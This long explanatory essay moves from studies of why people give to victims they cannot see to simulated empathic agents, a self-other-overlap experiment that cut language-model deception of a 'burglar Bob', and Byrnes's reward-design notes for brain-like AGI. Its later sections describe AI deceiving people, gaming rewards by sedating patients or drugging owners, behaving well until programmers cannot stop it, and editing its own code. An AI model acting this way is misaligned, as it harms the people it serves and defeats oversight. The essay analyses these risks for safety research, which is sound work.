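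In their next experiment, 60 students who expected to be asked for money moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were from moment to moment. Those who said they were good at managing their emotions were less upset by larger groups, while those who said they were bad at it reacted about equally to groups of all sizes. Nobody's feelings for the larger groups rose sharply and then fell, so Cameron and Payne infer that the skilled students held their feelings back from the start. In a third experiment, students told to dampen their feelings reacted less to groups than to individuals, but students told to let themselves feel did not.

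The first experiment's main results only just reached statistical significance, and 60 students is a small sample for comparing three group sizes and different levels of skill. The third experiment strengthens the case because the researchers used instructions to control the dampening themselves. Cameron and Payne also describe a 1994 experiment by Laura Shaw, Daniel Batson and Matthew Todd, in which people who expected helping to demand a lot from them chose to hear a less moving version of an appeal. Those people must have expected the moving version to affect them.

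So a famine report may be able to arouse feeling even when a reader reacts weakly, because the reader may have stopped the feeling before it began. This matters for the theories because, if the response depended on seeing or hearing distress, a report would arouse no feeling to dampen. It also makes the theories harder to test, since dampening and extinction both leave a reader unmoved. Cameron and Payne's method offers a way to distinguish the two, because removing the request for money should restore a feeling that people are holding back but not one they have unlearned.

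### When the news moves on

Outside the laboratory, news coverage influences which unseen victims people think about. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and recorded which received US government relief. Disasters were less likely to receive it if they happened when other events, such as the Olympic Games, filled the news. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at an ordinary time.

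The Olympics have no effect on how many people a flood leaves homeless, so Eisensee and Strömberg could conclude that the coverage itself made the difference. The reason is less certain. Television shows pictures of suffering, but voters also learn from it that a disaster has happened and that their government could help. Officials presumably hear about large disasters from their embassies anyway, but coverage may have moved them to pity or made them worry about looking callous.

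A single photograph had an even larger effect in September 2015, when newspapers around the world showed the body of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy who had drowned, on a Turkish beach. Paul Slovic and his colleagues later studied the daily records of a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees and found that average daily donations were about 55 times higher in the week after the photograph was published than in the week before. Most of the increase was gone within about six weeks, though donations were still somewhat higher than before the photograph appeared.

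The photograph doesn't contain a distress cue, though people often cite the response to it as proof that such a cue can move people when statistics can't. The boy lies face down and could be asleep. Anyone who was moved had to understand that he was dead, and perhaps to imagine his last minutes or his parents' grief. No donation could help him. Donors gave to other refugees, most of whom they would never see, so whatever they felt had already extended beyond the child in the picture.

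For weeks, politicians also argued about refugees, and people's friends shared the photograph and said that they had donated. A Swede who donated on 4 September might have done so out of grief for the boy or because everyone else was donating. The rapid decline in donations fits both explanations, because the photograph and the public conversation faded at the same time.

### What remains without the cues

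These studies suggest that seeing and hearing a victim usually increases concern, though often by less than the famous examples imply. They also show that people give to victims they cannot see or hear. In the 2007 study by Small and colleagues, people who read only statistics still gave a little over a dollar of the $5 they had earned. The Swedish refugee fund received donations every day before anyone had photographed Alan Kurdi.

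Some of this giving is for the sake of reputation. Gęsiarz and Crockett discuss the *dictator game*, in which one person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another person, usually an unseen stranger. Across many experiments, people give a little over a quarter of the money on average. When the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues arranged the game in 1994 so that not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, nearly two thirds of people gave nothing, while the rest gave something without any hope of credit.

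Norms account for another part. In 2007 the economist John List let some players take money from the stranger as well as give it. Far fewer of them gave anything than in the ordinary game, although the stranger was no better off. If players gave out of concern for the stranger, the extra option shouldn't have mattered much. Apparently many players gave to avoid making the meanest choice available. However, a stranger in a dictator game isn't suffering, so these experiments may exaggerate how much giving to famine victims depends on appearances.

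The best evidence on how reasoning affects giving comes from Small and colleagues, who taught some participants about the identifiable victim effect before asking them to donate. The lesson reduced gifts to the single child but did not change the smaller gifts to people described by statistics, as we would expect if those gifts depended little on spontaneous sympathy. Singer would have hoped that people who saw that distant strangers matter equally would correct the imbalance by giving more to them. The failed replication makes any conclusion from this study tentative.

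Researchers could also test the role of reasoning with a demanding memory task, which, according to Gęsiarz and Crockett, disrupts planning but not habits. If people gave less to famine relief while trying to remember a long number, their giving would probably depend partly on thinking the decision through.

The remaining possibility is extended feeling. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* cites brain research in which emotion played a major part in donations to a single identified person and a smaller part in donations to organizations. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, likewise separate what donors picture and feel from how much good they expect their money to do. Both papers suggest that feeling contributes less when the victim is abstract, without suggesting that it contributes nothing. Cameron and Payne's students felt more for eight children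 than for one when nobody had mentioned money, but they had seen photographs, so the experiment doesn't isolate feeling for victims people know only from words.

None of these experiments varies privacy, norms, reasoning and feeling at once, and none tests where the feeling came from. The motive may also change over time. After the photograph of Alan Kurdi appeared, about ten times as many people signed up for monthly donations to the Swedish Red Cross as in the previous month. Very few had cancelled by January, when the picture was no longer on the front pages. Some of those donors may still have been thinking about the boy, but others may have been giving out of principle or because they were embarrassed to cancel.

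## Tests in artificial agents and designs for brain-like AGI

Researchers decide what a simulated agent perceives, what rewards it and when it learns, so they can try removing one influence on its behavior while keeping others. They can't do this with a person, for example by removing a Swedish donor's principles but not her sympathy to see whether she still gives. Byrnes wants to go further and use an account of human concern to design the motives of a brain-like AGI. The simulations are too simple to test such a design, but they test some of its parts.

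### Two agents and one supply of food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated agents that each have an energy level to maintain. They based the setup on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one can reach it. In the simplest version, one agent, the possessor, controls the food, and its partner can do nothing. At each step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and stays low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

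Each agent has a *drive*, which measures how far its body is from a healthy state, and it earns reward by reducing that drive. Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is high and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is low. They compared four kinds of possessor. A selfish one responded only to its own energy. An observing one could also see the partner's energy but gained nothing when it rose. A coupled one couldn't see the partner's energy, but its drive included half of the partner's:

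*D* = *D*<sub>possessor</sub> + 0.5 × *D*<sub>partner</sub>

The last kind was both coupled and observing. With this formula, a hungry possessor lowers its total drive by 2.94 when it eats, and any coupled possessor lowers its total drive by 1.47 when it feeds a hungry partner.

Selfish and observing possessors rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short no matter how long they trained. Both kinds of coupled possessor learned to keep the two agents alive, but those that could see the partner's energy passed food more selectively, while the others passed it often, whether or not the partner needed it.

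Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move. Its partner then had about 300 steps to bring it food before the immobile agent died.

Some of these results followed from the design. Yoshida and Man show that in the simplest environment a selfish possessor does best by eating at every step, and the coupled possessors helped because the researchers had made helping rewarding. The observing possessor is more informative because it comes close to the experiment that could decide between Millidge and Byrnes. It observed the partner's state, earned reward only for its own, and developed no lasting habit of helping. This favours Byrnes only weakly, because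 the two energy levels reached the network through separate inputs, so it may never have formed a common concept of hunger through which concern for its own hunger could extend to the partner's. Yoshida and Man also recorded only what the possessor did, not how negatively it valued the partner's hunger.

### Reading a partner's expression

In these experiments the simulator supplied the partner's energy directly, whereas an animal has to infer how another is doing. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network, much as members of one species wince in the same way. The possessor learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression, and then applied it to the partner's expression.

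This design is close to Byrnes's circuit, which uses predictors trained on a person's own feelings to read other people's. The decoder trains only on data from the possessor's own body, so nothing that happens to the partner can make it unlearn what an expression means.

The results for the row of five squares show how many steps both agents survived, with Yoshida and Man's margins of error:

| What the possessor did with the partner's expression | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
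|---|---|---|
| Saw the expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Saw the energy decoded from it | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Shared the decoded drive | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Shared the drive and saw the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Shared the drive and saw the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at its ideal energy and got no food would survive about 333 steps, so possessors that only saw its condition gave it almost nothing.

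Yoshida and Man didn't expect coupled possessors with an untrained decoder to do so well, and they call for more experiments to explain the result. An untrained decoder turns the partner's expression into a meaningless number, but perhaps that number still changes when the partner eats, and in some runs happens to change in the direction that makes feeding the partner rewarding. If so, some agents helped without reading their partner's state correctly.

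The coupled possessor that can't see its partner differs from someone who donates to famine victims they never see, because the simulator fed the partner's true condition into the possessor's reward at every step. In the two simpler environments, nothing this possessor perceived depended on the partner. If the researchers had stopped its learning and removed the partner, it would presumably have kept passing food into an empty cage.

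### Artificial pain and burglar Bob

Earlier researchers tried to build empathy from artificial pain. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, describes a humanoid robot whose "pain" occurs when its sensor readings don't match its network's predictions, as when a part is damaged. After several injuries, the network also responded to sights that had accompanied them. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related model that adds a network imitating mirror neurons, and calls such work rudimentary. Feng, Zeng and Lu applied that model in 2022 to a task in which one agent rescues another.

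Mirror neurons respond to what an animal observes, so a rescue that relies on mirroring doesn't show what the rescuer would do if it observed nothing. Later projects rely more on imagination. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adds a model of other minds, and *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) simulates agents that take each other's perspective. An agent would need abilities like these to represent a victim it can't observe, but Yoshida and Man's observing possessor shows that an agent could represent the victim without helping.

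Researchers can also use language models to test whether similar representations of self and other change behaviour. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gave three models a story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains an expensive item and another a cheap one. In the story, the model wants to steal the expensive item, and Bob asks where it is. The researchers counted sending Bob to the wrong room as deception.

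They then trained the models on pairs of prompts. In one prompt, "you" plan to steal an item and must recommend a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you must recommend a room to him. The training made each network's internal activity more similar for the two prompts. Deception fell from 74% to 17% in the smallest model, and from 100% to 9% and 3% in the two larger ones. Asking the models to be honest had made almost no difference. At least 95% of the time, the trained models could still work out where Bob would think an object was, so they hadn't lost the distinction between Bob and themselves.

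It is less clear that the overlap caused the honesty. In the middle-sized model, the main measure of overlap didn't change, and the researchers found an increase only when they examined different layers. A model that had merely learned to name the room with the valuable item would also have counted as honest. That habit would probably carry over to their treasure-hunt story, in which the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether and the smallest deceived Bob almost every time. To test whether the overlap lasts once nothing maintains it, researchers could keep training the models on tasks that reward deceiving Bob and measure how quickly the honesty declines.

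Bob isn't suffering, and an honest answer helps him steal. But the experiment is still relevant to unseen victims, because a text-only model receives all its information about people as words, even when someone screams. The closest equivalent to a distress cue would be a vivid description of someone screaming, which researchers could compare with a calm statement that the person is in pain.

### A partner behind a wall

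None of the three experiments tested an agent on a victim it couldn't perceive. Yoshida and Man never removed the partner's signal after training, and Carauleanu and colleagues measured honesty, not help for anyone in trouble. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner came closer when they removed the caregiver who had rewarded helping, but the companion who needed help was still on the grid.

Researchers could build such a test from Yoshida and Man's row of squares. At first, the possessor would see the partner's expression and a lamp that lit up whenever the partner was hungry. A learned predictor would link the possessor's internal representation of the situation with the reaction that the expression produces. The researchers would then put the partner behind a wall, leave the lamp in view, and let the possessor continue learning for thousands of episodes. The possessor's reward would have to come from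 its own predictor, with no hidden connection to the partner's real energy.

If the predictor learns all the time, it should come to ignore the lamp, because no expression follows. If it learns only while a partner is in view, the possessor should keep sending food. The researchers could then add a lamp for a second partner that the possessor has never met, whose situation would be more like a famine victim's. They should also show the possessor that one compartment is empty while its lamp still lights. If the possessor kept sending food there, it would be responding to the lamp rather than to anyone's hunger.

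### The drives Byrnes would copy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has worked out how the human cortex learns and has built a brain-like AGI. It doesn't yet care about anyone, and its programmers ask him how to write its reward function, the code that determines what it finds rewarding. He would start with the two human drives he derives from his circuit, sympathy and the drive for approval. He would leave out the enjoyment of enemies' suffering, and in his circuit this only requires keeping the friend-or-enemy value positive.

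Leaving out spite might cause trouble, because a machine that had never felt it might not recognise it in people. Byrnes thinks the machine may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

A powerful machine driven by sympathy alone would be dangerous, because the surest way to make everyone feel good might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes wants the drive for approval to prevent this, since it leads people to take pride in following norms and respecting each other's wishes. He argues that sympathy can be strong enough to matter without overriding everything else, but he doesn't know what range of strengths would achieve this.

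The drive for approval is also less reliable when nobody is watching. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a far more capable machine might know that nobody could catch it. He tentatively concludes that pride can survive without an audience, as when someone tries to live up to a cartoon character they admire, but only under certain conditions. He also expects a machine to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on the impression it makes.

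To give a machine these drives, programmers would need to label its concepts of human emotions so that the reward function could use them. Yoshida and Man's agents could infer each other's states because their expressions had the same source, but a machine without a human body can't assume that it expresses its states as humans do. Byrnes therefore leans towards letting the machine watch a lot of video and form its own concepts of what people feel, which programmers would then find in its network and label. He doubts that they could write the concepts by hand, because most of the work is connecting an emotion with everything else in the world. They would also have no complete model of human emotions to work from.

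The machine would then have to use these concepts when it thought about people. Byrnes would give it detectors for faces, speech and other human signs, which he expects ordinary machine learning to provide. He would probably also make paying attention to people slightly rewarding. Videos could train its sympathy, but it would have to talk with real people to develop a desire for approval. Its programmers could choose whose approval it wanted.

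### Whom the machine would count

Face and speech detectors would give the machine's concern a starting point, but they wouldn't determine how far it spread. The machine might care about people as little as most people care about bacteria if its moral circle were too narrow, or use resources on teddy bears that could have helped people if it were too wide.

Human examples give little guidance about the cases in between. People differ in whether they care about flies, and someone who regards bees as automatons may start to care about them because their friends do. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, realistic statues in the Near East seemed alive to adults, who fed them, dressed them and took them to visit other statues. An AGI would face a similar problem, since a face detector would also respond to photographs and computer-generated faces.

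His gut feeling is that the machine should care about people and not animals, and that it would still treat animals well because people want that, at least when people don't have to give anything up. This would do little for farm animals, because treating them better does require people to give something up.

Most of the people an AGI affected would also be out of its sight. If it managed a grain supply, it would know them as names and figures. Its concern would have to extend from people whose faces it saw in videos to people listed in a table, and Byrnes doesn't explain in his notes how programmers would check that it had.

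In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that would infer how other agents model the world, including what they want, and then act to fulfil those wishes. It would need no distress detectors. Because it would act on a model of each person, it could in principle help someone it had never seen. But the designers would have to build in the rule that it should fulfil others' wishes, since the agent wouldn't learn that motive from understanding them. Da Costa and colleagues describe this part of their proposal mathematically and don't test it.

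### Fewer cries and the same pain

It would be simpler to reward a machine directly for reducing signs of suffering. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed building rewards from measurable quantities such as health metrics, income, and pleasure or pain, combined to suit the user's goals. Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable machine would find ways to raise the measurements without doing what anyone wanted, which is called *specification gaming*. A machine rewarded for its owner's daily steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for its owner's sleep could drug the owner.

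*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* applies the objection to distress. An AI rewarded for reducing distress signals could force people to give fewer, or alter people so that they give fewer. Suppose a hospital robot loses a point for every cry its microphone picks up. Finding and treating the cause of a patient's pain might take an hour and stop nine cries in ten, while sedating the patient would take a minute and stop them all. The robot could also shut the door or punish patients who cry. Treating the pain would score worst of these options. Mencius's gentleman does something similar on a small scale when he stays away from the kitchen to avoid hearing the animals.

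Programmers improve today's systems by correcting such behaviour when they notice it. Byrnes expects this method to fail once a machine can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. The machine would treat the programmers as another obstacle, and might behave well until they could no longer stop it.

The reward could instead depend on what the machine believes about the patient. Shutting the door would then not improve the reward, because the machine would know that the patient was still in pain. Sedating the patient would improve it only if sedation really ended the suffering. But the heroin problem would remain, and the machine could still think about something else, as people do. The approach would also require programmers to label the right concept, and the label to stay accurate as the machine learns.

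### Whether to stop the training

Byrnes calls the remaining difficulty the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If a system labels situations as good or bad, and these labels train the machine's gut reactions, the programmers have to decide whether the training should ever stop.

If training continues, the reactions fit the labels more and more closely, including the labels' mistakes. In the earlier example of the girl and her brother, continued training on famine reports left her responding only to cries. The same could happen to a machine whose face and speech detectors kept training its sympathy, and it would then stop being concerned about anyone it knew only from records. A machine that plans could also learn to produce the labels directly, like the robot with the sedative. Even labels that work well today may fail later, because new technology can create situations in which they no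 longer match what the programmers meant.

If training of the reactions stops, the labels can't distort them any further, but the concepts behind them keep changing as the machine learns. Suppose a machine learned sympathy from ordinary people and later had to deal with a human mind copied onto a computer. It might care about the copy, ignore it, or care about a chatbot that merely imitated one, and no further training would correct a mistake. The order in which it learned things would also matter, because a reaction that happened to be strong when the training stopped would stay strong.

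Gated learning avoids the crudest form of this choice, but someone still has to decide when the machine learns. If it learned only when people were present, it would get no correction about the absent people it affected most.

Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable and describes repeatedly rejecting one and then the other. He now mostly favours continued training, because that is how people already live. He hopes that an AGI with good values would use foresight to protect those values. He would also have it focus first on understanding the dangers of more powerful AI and discussing them with people, so that it would face some of the unfamiliar situations only after it had started work on the problem. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse.

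He has also changed his mind about what gated learning achieves. In *Perils*, he used it to help explain why he wouldn't vaporize a planet of aliens for a bubble tea. In the 2026 notes, he says that pausing the training doesn't by itself produce kindness, and can just as well produce phobias. It matters more that the reward depends on the right thing, in this case his belief about whether the aliens are happy. That makes the labelling of concepts even more important.

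An AGI might also decide for itself which experiences shape its motives. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants, or even edit its own code. This could protect its concern for strangers if it already cared about them, but an AGI that didn't care could avoid the people who might have taught it to.

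### A different body and a different childhood

Byrnes warns against simply copying human instincts, because they have only operated in people with human bodies, who grew up in human cultures and thought at human speed. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, add that a faithful copy of the brain would include its prejudices and capacity for war. They also point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a good copy might behave unexpectedly if it had different experiences. They recommend copying only selected features, such as the ability to cooperate.

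In the discussion of *Perils*, a reader suggests that people should raise an AGI as they raise children, by talking to it and teaching it. Byrnes agrees that upbringing matters, but thinks that no upbringing can make up for a bad reward function. He points to twins, who have similar personalities even when different families in the same country raise them. He adds that an AGI will keep learning after it leaves the laboratory, in a world its programmers can't control. The twins are good evidence that inborn differences matter among people, but weak evidence about machines, because even twins raised apart both have human bodies and human childhoods.

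Today's AI systems also learn in a different order from children. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) explain that people first learn about the world by acting in it and then attach language to what they have learned. Most current systems start with text that others have selected, and add images and actions later. A child has been hungry many times before she hears the word "famine", so the word can come to trigger her own reaction to hunger. A language model can write well about famine, but it has never been hungry and has no such reaction.

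Yet language models often respond kindly to descriptions of people in trouble. The reader of *Perils* who attributed people's concern for distant beings to culture and reasoning also said he would rather have the world ruled by something with the morality of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, than by a randomly chosen person. Byrnes replied that he thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate what people have written. In pretraining, a model learns to predict human text and then produces text by the same process, so it can express pity because people do.

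He doesn't expect this to protect anyone for long. He thinks reinforcement learning will increasingly shape language models, competition will favour persistent machines that bend rules, and a later kind of AI won't learn by imitating people. If he is wrong about the last point, his design may never be needed. Either way, the kindness of language models is poor evidence about his circuit, because they learned it from the writing of people who already had social drives.
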